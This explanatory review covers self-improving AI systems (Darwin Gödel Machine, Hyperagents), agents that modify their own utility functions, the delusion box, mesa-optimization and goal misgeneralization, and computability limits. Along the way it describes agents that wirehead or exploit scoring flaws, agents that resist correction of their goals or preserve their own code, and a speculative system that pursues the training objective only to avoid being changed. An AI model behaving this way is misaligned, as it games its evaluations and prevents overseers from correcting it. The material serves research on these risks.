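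*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. This avoids a weakness of the success-story algorithm, which could mistake luck or a general upward trend for the effect of a change. On a benchmark, the old and new versions can attempt the same tasks from the same starting state. Luck still matters because a language model's output is partly random, but it matters less as the number of tasks grows.

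### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, each consisting of Python code around a language model whose weights never change. The archive starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
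2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement, worded like a request to a software developer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes its child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it did well enough.
5. The system stores the child if it runs and can still edit code.

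If an agent has solved a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ working children, its chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

An agent that solves 40% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.054. An agent that solves only 20% but has no children gets 0.047, so the system tries it almost as often.

A child can enter the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. Its score affects only how often the system picks it as a parent later. Unlike in the success-story algorithm, a change that does harm at first can still lead to a better agent. In one run, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their own parents.

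### Gains, cost and transfer

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of reported problems in real Python projects, and an agent succeeds if its repair passes tests it cannot see. Polyglot consists of smaller programming exercises in six languages. They also ran versions with one part of the system changed:

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
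| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |

The archive mattered most. Without it, the system made almost no progress. Self-modification mattered less, since SWE-bench scores still rose by 19 points, nearly two thirds of the full gain, when the starting agent wrote every change. Letting improved agents write the changes added the other 11 points.

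The Polyglot scores in the table come from a small sample of tasks. On the full benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% of tasks and the starting agent solved 14.2%. A smaller gain is expected on the full benchmark because choosing the best of many agents by their scores on a few tasks partly selects for luck.

One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The versions without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each, so the comparison matches the number of cycles but not the spending. Gains from a fixed modifier reportedly tapered off quickly, which suggests that doubling its budget would not have closed the gap. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Zhang and colleagues don't report repeated runs on SWE-bench.

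The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench in which people had checked that every task was solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had released that version, published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these tasks had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) rates the benchmark "Flawed". These faults cast more doubt on the scores than on the gain, because the starting agent and its descendants used the same model on the same tasks. But the faulty tests may also have misdirected the search, since a descendant got no credit for a correct repair that they rejected.

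Tests on other tasks and models give stronger evidence that the changes were useful, at least for the agent that evolved on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, which was not used in its evolution, it scored 28.9%, about twice the starting agent's score. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the starting agent scored 19.0%. Its editing tool could view selected lines and replace a piece of text, while the original could only overwrite the whole file. The agent also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. Part of the gain therefore came from adding features that the deliberately basic starting agent lacked.

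The agent that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini doing the exercises transferred poorly to other models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 32.0% and the evolved one 33.3%, a difference of about three tasks in 225. The gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was similarly small. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but most of the changes seem to have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini. Replacing o3-mini in the starting agent also raised its score slightly more than 80 cycles of self-modification had.

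People set the language models, the rule for choosing parents, the archive and the evaluation, and these stayed fixed. People also wrote the instructions for how o1 should diagnose failures. An agent could in principle rewrite the scripts that train a language model, but Zhang and colleagues left this for future work because training is expensive.

### A better agent and a better improver

In a self-modifying system, an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving agents. For example, a fixed improver that adds two points per round will produce a steadily rising score. The improver may also still be getting better when the score rises more slowly, because the remaining tasks may be harder.

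Zhang and colleagues argue that as agents in their system get better at coding, they also get better at modifying themselves, because modifying a coding agent is a coding task. Their results offer some support. In the full system, 51.3% of the modified agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent wrote every change. But these figures only measure whether the modified agents work and don't measure how much better they are than the agents they came from.

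The Huxley-Gödel Machine of Wang, Piękos and colleagues is based on the view that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. It instead judges each agent by the pooled test results of that agent and all its descendants. Suppose every agent is tested on 20 tasks. Agent A solves 12 and its two children solve 6 each, while agent B solves 8 and its two children solve 11 and 14. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be about 2.7 times as likely to choose A as B for the next parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B, because B's lineage solved 33 of 60 tasks and A's solved 24 of 60. Wang and colleagues report better results than the Darwin Gödel Machine on both benchmarks, with less computing time.

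An earlier system, STOP, measured its improver more directly. Eric Zelikman and colleagues began with a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of some code and keeps the best one. They then ran this improver on its own code, and scored each new version by using it to improve programs for other tasks and measuring how well those programs performed. Improvers got better over successive rounds with GPT-4, but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. A language model must already be fairly capable before its changes to an improver help more than they harm.

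### Hyperagents

An agent that gets better at a task other than coding, such as writing poetry, does not thereby get better at editing its own program. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the agent into a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies code. Both belong to one program, called a hyperagent, and the meta agent can edit all of it, including itself. Gödel Agent (Xunjian Yin and colleagues, 2024) could already rewrite the code that decides on its rewrites, so *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups it with hyperagents. Hyperagents combine this ability with the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive.

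The first meta agent receives little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. It can read the results of earlier evaluations and the number of cycles remaining. It no longer has a fixed diagnosis step, so it must work out what went wrong and what to change.

Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment five times and report medians. On the whole Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to that of the original system, which had instructions written specially for coding. Two other tasks were evolved together in the same runs: predicting whether a machine learning conference accepted a paper, and writing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. These are the scores on test tasks that the agents never saw while evolving:

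| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| The same, with instructions rewritten by people | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the first meta agent fixed | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 exaggerates the improvement in judging papers, because the starting agent scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format. In one run, an agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so guessing would score about one half. A reviewing agent designed by people scored 0.63. Hyperagents also had higher medians than the version with instructions rewritten by people, but the difference was not statistically significant, so they did about as well without that extra human work.

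In the robot experiment, agents evolved by writing rewards for walking forward. In the test, they had to write a reward that would get the robot's body as high as possible. A reward for height itself scored 0.348, because the robot learned only to stand tall. Hyperagents usually wrote rewards that made it jump. As with the simulated bird looking for worms, the measure of success was not the best reward to train on.

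### Testing the improver by itself

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the meta agent had learned something useful beyond these two tasks. They froze a meta agent $M$, gave it a starting task agent $A$ and let it produce up to $k$ new agents. The measure, improvement@k, is the gain of the best one:

$$\text{imp@}k = \max_{A' \in \{A_1,\dots,A_k\}} \text{score}(A') - \text{score}(A).$$

In practice, they picked the best agent on one set of tasks and measured its gain on another. Because $M$ cannot change during the test, a higher value means $M$ was already a better improver when the test began.

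The new task was grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which had played no part in the earlier runs. To choose what to transfer, Zhang and colleagues looked for hyperagents whose descendants had improved quickly. A gain of ten points two generations later counted as only 3.6. They then transferred the meta agent, the task agent, both or neither, and allowed 50 new agents each time:

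| Transferred | Median gain | Gains in the five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 |

The meta agent accounts for almost all of the benefit, and every run with a transferred meta agent beat every run with neither part. Meta agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine with rewritten instructions gave no gain when transferred in the same way. This is good evidence that hyperagents had become better at making improvements, and that this ability was not specific to papers or robots.

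The transferred programs contained code that was not in the initial program and that nobody had asked for. They kept a history of scores and notes on which changes had worked and why. Some checked whether an agent was giving nearly every item the same answer. After one check found the agent that accepted 99% of papers, accuracy rose from 49% to 63%. Others planned large changes while many cycles remained and cautious ones near the end.

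The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting point, however. The first grading agent also scored zero because of its output format, so much of the 0.62 could come from a meta agent that fixed the format. When Zhang and colleagues started instead from a grader designed by experts, 200 further cycles raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. Transfer from earlier runs clearly gave the system a head start, but the advantage shrank with time. After 200 cycles in which the meta agent could keep changing, hyperagents that started from transferred programs scored 0.64 and those that started from scratch scored 0.61. That difference was not significant, so it is unclear whether transfer raises the score the system can eventually reach.

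In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) say that recursive self-improvement requires an improver not only to become better at improving, but also to use what it has gained to help produce its own next improvement. They found no robot study that had isolated this effect, and they propose a two-round experiment to do so. In such a test for hyperagents, an early meta agent and a later one could each revise the same meta agent with the same budget. Researchers would then freeze the two revised versions and compare their improvement@k. If the later meta agent's revision did better, that agent would have become better at improving meta agents as well as task agents.

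### How much of the loop people still design

In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025), Tennison Liu and Mihaela van der Schaar argue that existing agents improve through fixed loops designed by people. They expect such a loop to fail when the tasks change or the agent outgrows it. They propose instead that agents manage their own learning by assessing what they can do, deciding what and how to learn, and evaluating how well their learning is going.

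Hyperagents partly meet this objection. Their notes and score histories help them assess themselves, and they revise their methods when a change has failed. The transfer results also show that the methods can still work when the task changes. But hyperagents decide only *how* to learn. People chose the tasks, the language models, the evaluation and the number of cycles, and in the main experiments they also chose the rule for selecting parents. Zhang and colleagues report preliminary trials in which hyperagents could change that rule too. They reply that every real system keeps some parts fixed, and that theirs opens more of the system to change.

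Liu and van der Schaar discuss how agents and people should share these responsibilities, and do not require full automation. There is good reason to keep at least the evaluation outside the agent's control, because some self-improving agents have raised their scores without doing the task any better, by exploiting a difference between what people wanted and what the scoring measured. A test used to decide which changes to accept favours anything that raises the score, and an archive passes a successful trick on to later generations just as it passes on a better editing tool.

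In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 saw the benchmark's hidden tests when it proposed changes, so it could have suggested code that contained the answers. Zhang and colleagues read the records and modified code and found no sign of this. In *Hyperagents*, neither the task agent nor the meta agent could see the final test tasks. Scores on unseen tasks reveal whether an agent has memorised its training tasks, but not whether it exploits a mistake in the scoring program, because the same mistake will raise its score on the test tasks too.

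## When the learner can change what it is finally judged by

A hyperagent might exploit a mistake in its scoring program, but it cannot edit that program. A learner that could edit its final objective would seem to have an easier way to get a high score, like the outer loop that multiplies its loss by zero. Whether it would make such an edit depends on which objective it uses to judge the edit.

### Three ways to judge a new objective

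*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies idealised agents that, at each step, take an ordinary action and also choose the utility function they will use from the next step on. A utility function gives every history of actions and observations a number between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of these numbers. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and its utility is the reward it receives. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

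Everitt and colleagues compare three agents:

- The **hedonistic** agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- The **ignorant** agent scores the future with its current function, but predicts that it will go on choosing moves as it does now, whatever it has changed.
- The **realistic** agent also scores the future with its current function, and it correctly predicts how its changed self would play.

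Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the original function gives 0.6 per step for serious play and 0.1 for random moves. After the switch every move scores 1, so assume that the agent moves at random. A constant score of $c$ per step, counted from the next step on, is worth $c/(1-0.9) = 10c$. The agents then evaluate their two options as follows:

| Agent | Keep the original function | Switch to "always 1" |
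|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent switches and the realistic one refuses. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may switch by accident and then score 1 by its original function instead of the 6 it predicted.

Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. Switching to the constant function is always optimal for a hedonistic agent, because no utility can exceed 1. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The proof shows that, at each step, choosing a successor that would act worse after some possible observation lowers expected utility, so an optimal agent does not choose it. Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for agents that change themselves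 only for a strict gain. The newer proof also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

These agents compute expected utilities perfectly and know what each self-modification will do, which no real learner can do. Refusing to change the utility function also causes problems. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent will prefer to remove that mechanism, because its later self would pursue something else. The agent may also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility.

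The Gödel machine judges changes as the realistic agent does, but also requires a proof. Schmidhuber allows it to replace its utility function and its target theorem if it can prove that the new versions are better according to the old ones. A replacement could pass this test because a different reward can serve the original goal better, as the novelty bonus did for the simulated bird. But the machine would then judge all later rewrites by the new function, and a bird that valued only novelty might next rewrite itself to skip eating. The proof for the first replacement has to rule this out, because it must also cover later rewrites.

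### Replacing the observations

An agent can leave its utility function alone and still corrupt the information that goes into it. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a "delusion box", a program that the agent writes and that processes every observation before the agent receives it:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

Here $o^e_t$ is what the environment sends and $d_t$ is the agent's program, which at first passes everything through unchanged. The agents are idealised versions of Hutter's AIXI, which considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. Ring and Orseau assume that they have already explored enough to consider the box's existence likely. They then ask which agents would use it:

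- A **reinforcement-learning** agent uses the box, because its reward is part of the observation and it can set the reward to 1.
- A **goal-seeking** agent uses it if its goal is a certain pattern of observations, since it can produce that pattern more quickly than it could reach the goal.
- A **prediction-seeking** agent earns utility for each correct prediction, so it uses the box to make its observations predictable.
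- A **knowledge-seeking** agent earns utility by ruling out possible environments. Observations it has written itself rule out nothing further about the world, so it does not use the box consistently.

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box's existence and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least $P$ per step. Not using it gives at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would receive the full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once $P > 1/(2-\bar r)$ at the latest. If $\bar r = 0.5$, this threshold is two thirds.

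Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. That is a strong conclusion to draw from informal arguments about agents that no computer could run. The agent's objective also doesn't favor any particular task, and it might spend forever observing tosses of a fair coin, because each toss rules out about half of the remaining programs that could have produced the sequence.

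In a second version of the model, the environment can overwrite the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with the box already gets the maximum reward at every step, so it can lose reward only if it is replaced with a program that doesn't use the box. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code.

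They add that the Gödel machine's proof requirement would not prevent an agent from using the box. For example, one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever a certain input is "11", regardless of what caused it. If the machine could produce that input itself, it could prove that doing so was useful by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues' realistic chess agent has the same weakness, since it would not edit its utility function but might reprogram the chessboard to report wins.

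One proposed remedy is to define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of over its raw observations. Falsifying an observation then brings no utility, because the world as the agent models it has not changed. This requires an accurate model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Someone must also identify which part of the model corresponds to what people care about.

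### Objectives that match only in training

A system's objective can also differ from the intended one without any deliberate change. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider training that produces a system which itself searches for good plans. They call the criterion used in training the base objective. For a learned learner, this is the meta-objective. The criterion that the trained system uses in its own search is the mesa-objective, from a Greek word they translate as "below". If the system plans perfectly, the two are related by

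$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

Training selects the parameters $\theta$ only by the behaviour $\pi_\theta$ they produce, so it cannot distinguish two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour on the training tasks. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will score equally well. In a building with blue doors and red furniture, the one that seeks red things will navigate skilfully to the furniture.

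Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why training might favour the wrong objective. Many objectives usually fit the training tasks, and some of the wrong ones are simpler than the right one. A proxy can also save computation, much as a penalty for thirst helped a short-lived agent to find food. Because children dislike pain, they don't have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces their chances of reproducing twenty years later, as they would if they cared only about spreading their genes.

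Even if the reward perfectly measures what people want, the trained system may still pursue something else. This problem is different from the collapse under self-grading, where the reward failed to measure what people wanted.

The argument applies only to systems that search using an internal objective, and Hubinger and colleagues say it is poorly understood when training produces such systems. They considered the closest existing work to be meta-learning research on networks such as RL², which learn through changes in their activations. In a more speculative case they describe, a system understands the base objective and pursues it only to stop training from changing its own objective. Its own objective then no longer affects its behaviour during training, so training has little influence on that objective.

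### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a mismatch of this kind in CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin.

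The agent did collect the coin slightly more often than a policy that couldn't see the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) trained a similar agent and also measured a small excess, of 3.63%. It suggests that the excess may arise only because the agent is good at staying alive and not getting stuck.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. But the researchers knew to vary the coin's position, while the people who chose Disco103's 103 environments would have to guess which accidental regularities those environments share.

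In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which required a key, and keys were scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. In a maze experiment, the agent had learned to find a yellow line, but nothing in its training determined whether colour or shape mattered. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

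These experiments used small networks. They are historical evidence of how training can fail, but they don't measure how often it fails in today's large models. They also show only which goals the agents appeared to pursue. The CoinRun agent may have had a habit of moving right and no internal objective. The results therefore support one part of Hubinger and colleagues' argument, that a correct reward does not determine which goal a system will pursue in new situations.

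### Letting goals evolve

Everitt and colleagues treat stable goals as a safety property. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) argues that an advanced system should be able to revise its goals, and that fixed ones would not last anyway. Human values are ambiguous and keep changing, so a precise copy of them may not be coherent. The system's adaptable parts may find ways around its fixed parts, or the system may persuade or bribe someone to change them. Goertzel proposes giving the system metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change.

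His *goal stability* metagoal asks each change to be smaller than the last. If $G(t)$ is the system's set of goals at time $t$ and $d$ measures the distance between two sets, then

$$d\big(G(t+N),\,G(t)\big) < c\; d\big(G(t),\,G(t-N)\big), \qquad c<1.$$

If $c = 0.8$ and the first change has size 1, the second is smaller than 0.8, the third is smaller than 0.64, and so on. The changes, including the first, add up to less than 5, so the goals eventually settle.

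Goertzel expects random influences to keep real changes from shrinking to zero, but argues that the metagoal will still prevent unlimited drift. He relies on the contraction mapping theorem, under which a process that brings *any two* starting points closer together by a factor $c$ leads from every starting point to the same fixed point. But the metagoal only compares successive changes in a single system. Two systems with different goals could both satisfy it without coming any closer to each other, so there may be nothing to pull a system back after a random push. If noise adds 0.1 to each change in the example, the changes level off at 0.5, and a hundred such changes in the same direction would move the goals by 50. Goertzel presents his proofs only as sketches and lists several ways they could fail, including strong noise and a metagoal that loses influence over time.

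In one version of Goertzel's alternative, *moderated goal evolution*, each change may be at most some size $k$. This limits how fast the goals can change but not how far, since $n$ changes can move them by $nk$. The system may also revise the metagoal and the measure $d$, provided those change slowly too. Suppose it makes $d$ 1% less sensitive in every interval. After about 70 intervals, the rule will allow a change twice as large as the original limit, and after 700, one more than a thousand times as large. Goertzel assumes that the measures stay within a fixed, bounded set, which could prevent this, but then someone has to choose the set and the system must not change it.

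Goertzel would also loosen the limits when a system has long failed to satisfy its goals. This makes sense if the goals are impossible. But wanting one's goals to be satisfied, whatever they are, is the hedonistic agent's standard, and the easiest way to meet it is to adopt easier goals. Goertzel accepts that his proposals offer no guarantees and hopes only to make good outcomes more likely. His case is strongest when the original goal was a mistake, which is the situation the realistic agent handles worst.

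### Improvement without a fixed criterion

If every criterion can change, it is unclear what "improvement" means. Suppose a system's objective and behaviour are both compass directions, and its score is the cosine of the angle between them. The two start out aligned. The system then turns its objective by 10 degrees and adjusts its behaviour to match. The adjustment raises its score from 0.985 to 1 under the new objective but lowers it from 1 to 0.985 under the old one.

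After 18 such turns, the system does the opposite of what it did at first and scores −1 on its original objective. After 36, it is back where it began, even though each adjustment was an improvement by the newest objective at the time. Judging changes this way therefore doesn't guarantee lasting progress. Using the original objective to judge every change does guarantee it, but then the system's final goal has not really changed.

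A third possibility is to judge how the goals change instead of where they end up. Goertzel points to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for a state in which a person's principles and particular judgements support one another after repeated revision. This requires no fixed list of values, but it makes coherence a lasting criterion. Coherence is also easy to achieve in unwelcome ways. For example, a chess agent that gives every outcome a utility of 1 has no conflicts among its goals, but it also has no reason to prefer winning to losing.

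## What computability rules out

A system may be unable to tell whether a rewrite meets a standard, even when the standard is fixed and perfectly clear. Suppose the standard is that a program must return the right answer on every input. Computability theory, which studies what programs can do with unlimited time and memory, shows that no program can check every possible rewrite against this standard.

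### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to say which, for any program and any input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve it:

1. Suppose a program $H$ could. Given any program $p$ and input $x$, it always finishes and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Use $H$ to write another program, $D$. Given a program $p$, $D$ runs $H$ to find out what $p$ does when its input is its own text. If the output is "halts", $D$ enters an endless loop. If the output is "runs forever", $D$ stops.
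3. Now run $D$ on its own text. If $H$ outputs "halts", $D$ loops forever, and if $H$ outputs "runs forever", $D$ stops.
4. $H$ is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

The proof doesn't depend on how $H$ works, so it also covers an $H$ that rewrites itself before answering.

In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every program whether it has a given property of this kind.

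For example, suppose a checker could tell whether any given program sorts every list correctly. To find out whether $p$ halts on $x$, write a program $q$ that first runs $p$ on $x$, ignores the result, and then sorts the list it was given. If $p$ halts on $x$, $q$ sorts every list correctly, and if $p$ runs forever, $q$ never returns anything. Running the checker on $q$ would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

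A self-modifying system therefore cannot have an acceptance test that correctly decides, for every proposed rewrite, whether the rewrite behaves as required on all inputs. This is true even if the only requirement is that the rewrite give the same answers as the present code. If the present code is an ordinary sorting program, $q$ meets that requirement only if $p$ halts.

### What a system can still check

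Rice's theorem rules out a test that always gives an answer, is never wrong and works for every program. A test that gives up one of these can still be useful. The Gödel machine rejects every rewrite it has not proved useful, so it misses some good ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs each new agent on at most 60 tasks, so it can misjudge an agent. Running an agent for an hour is enough to decide whether it passes 60 tests in that time.

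A system can also limit itself to rewrites that are easy to check. For example, if one verified part sorts any list and another removes repeated neighbours, running them in that order gives a sorted list without repeats. The system doesn't need a general test, because the proof follows from how the program was built.

The halting problem is decidable for a computer with fixed memory and no new input. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory has about $10^{301}$ possible states. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state, so it will never stop. Nobody could wait that long, so the obstacle for real machines is the computing time required.

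### Why rewriting the improver adds no computing power

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, considers what a system could compute if it could rewrite every part of itself. Let $A$ be a resource that answers questions, such as a database. It may also be empty. A decision task $D$ is a yes-or-no question about every whole number, and $D \le_T A$ means that some program with access to $A$ always finishes and answers it correctly. The tasks within reach of $A$ form the class

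$$\mathcal{C}(A) = \{D : D \le_T A\}.$$

The definition sets no limit on time or memory.

A single description $s_t$ contains the solver, the stored data, the training code, the evaluator and the improver at time $t$. Each step turns $s_t$ into $s_{t+1} = T(s_t)$, where $T$ is computable from $A$. The improver can replace the evaluator, the solver or itself. Lu's closure theorem states that if this process finishes on every input with the right answer to $D$, then $D$ is in $\mathcal{C}(A)$.

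The proof uses one ordinary program with access to $A$, which computes the first description, applies $T$ repeatedly, and reads off the answer at the end. The program treats the improver as stored data, so the proof holds however often the improver changes. The number of rewrites needs no fixed limit and can be determined as the process runs.

If $A$ is empty, a self-improving system can solve only problems that some fixed program also solves, so it cannot solve the halting problem. Schmidhuber likewise says that a Gödel machine is no more computationally powerful than a traditional computer.

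The theorem covers the whole process, including the choice of solver. This matters because for any single input, one of two trivial programs, "print yes" or "print no", is correct, and the difficulty is in choosing between them.

Lu stresses that closure does not limit practical improvement. An agent could store the answers for 0, 1, 2 and so on in a table and answer more and more questions instantly without leaving $\mathcal{C}(A)$. Two programs in the same class can differ in speed by a factor of a million. Lu adds that the theorem cannot show that future gains will be small, or that machines will need people for every useful improvement.

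A system can solve more problems if it never has to declare an answer final. Take a program that simulates $p$, outputting "runs forever" unless $p$ stops, when it switches to "halts". It changes its answer at most once, and the answer it settles on is right for every $p$. But no general method can tell whether a current answer of "runs forever" is final. If some computable rule could always pick a moment when the answer was right, the program and the rule together would solve the halting problem.

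### Knowing when learning is complete

A learner with a teacher faces a similar difficulty, because it has to recognise when it has learned enough to do without the teacher. In an example of Lu's, the answer for a whole number $n$ depends only on its last three binary digits $b_1, b_2, b_3$, starting with the lowest:

$$f_\theta(n) = \theta_1 b_1 + \theta_2 b_2 + \theta_3 b_3 \pmod 2.$$

Each $\theta_i$ is 0 or 1, which gives eight possible targets. The true one is $(1,1,0)$, but the learner has to find this out by asking for the answers to particular numbers. Suppose it asks about 3, 5 and 6:

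| Number | Digits $b_1, b_2, b_3$ | Answer if $\theta = (1,1,0)$ | Answer if $\theta = (0,0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The replies fit both targets, which disagree about the number 1. The third question added no information because each binary digit of 6 is the sum, modulo 2, of the corresponding digits of 3 and 5, so the answer for 6 had to be the sum, modulo 2, of the first two answers. If the learner asks about 1 instead of 6, the replies are 0, 1 and 1, and only $(1,1,0)$ fits, which determines the answer for every whole number. No method can guarantee this in fewer than three questions, since each yes-or-no reply can at best halve the eight possibilities.

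The learner may rewrite the program that proposes its questions. A guard rejects any question whose answer already follows from earlier replies and replaces it with one from a prepared list (here 1, 2 and 4), so the learner always finishes in three questions, however bad its proposals are. This guarantee holds only if the learner cannot alter the guard or the record of replies.

The guarantee also depends on knowing that only three digits matter. Here that is obvious from the formula, but Lu proves that no general procedure can extract such knowledge from arbitrary code. Suppose the learner has just two candidate programs:

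- The first outputs 0 for every number.
- The second outputs 1 for the number $t$ if some program $p$ halts within $t$ steps, and 0 otherwise.

Both candidates always finish. To know when it can stop asking, the learner needs a finite list of test numbers that includes at least one on which the candidates differ, if they differ anywhere. If $p$ halts after 5,000 steps, the list must contain a number of at least 5,000. If $p$ never halts, the candidates are identical and any list is valid. A procedure that always produced a valid list would solve the halting problem, because running the second candidate on each number in the list would reveal whether $p$ ever halts.

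The difficulty arises only because the two candidates might be identical. If they are guaranteed to differ, the learner can try one number after another until it finds one on which they disagree.

A learner without this knowledge can still settle for a small risk of error. Lu compared several rules for dismissing the teacher, on artificial tasks with 8, 12 or 16 digits. In one setting, 99% of the inputs came from a limited set and the rest could be anything. A learner that had the prepared list needed 12 answers on average and ended with a perfect solver every time. Another rule tested the solver on fresh examples and allowed an error rate of up to 2%. It dismissed the teacher in 91% of trials, with an average error of 0.3%, but used about 950 answers per trial. (Lu notes that a less wasteful statistical test might need fewer.)

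The common rule of thumb of stopping once the predictions no longer change was less reliable. When 10% of the inputs could be anything, it ended the teaching too early in 32% of trials, leaving a solver with an error rate above 2%.

Lu also let a learner keep revising its list of questions from one task to the next, and changed which inputs were common partway through. With 12 digits, the share of inputs that the replies had settled so far, averaged over the course of learning, was 50% with revision and 9% without. But a fixed rule that always asked about the largest unsettled group of inputs reached 53% and examined about a sixty-fifth as many samples.

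### Answers from outside

In the three-digit example, the learner could already compute each of the eight targets with a one-line program. It lacked only the information to choose among them, which the teacher supplied. The documents that Dr. Zero retrieves and the benchmark scores that guide a hyperagent can help in the same way.

An outside source $E$ extends what a system can compute only if it answers questions that no program using $A$ could answer. Lu shows that everything the system can then decide is computable from $A$ and $E$ together. If $E$ is itself computable from $A$, the class of problems the system can decide stays the same. If not, even a simple program that passes each question to $E$ can decide something new, without any self-improvement.

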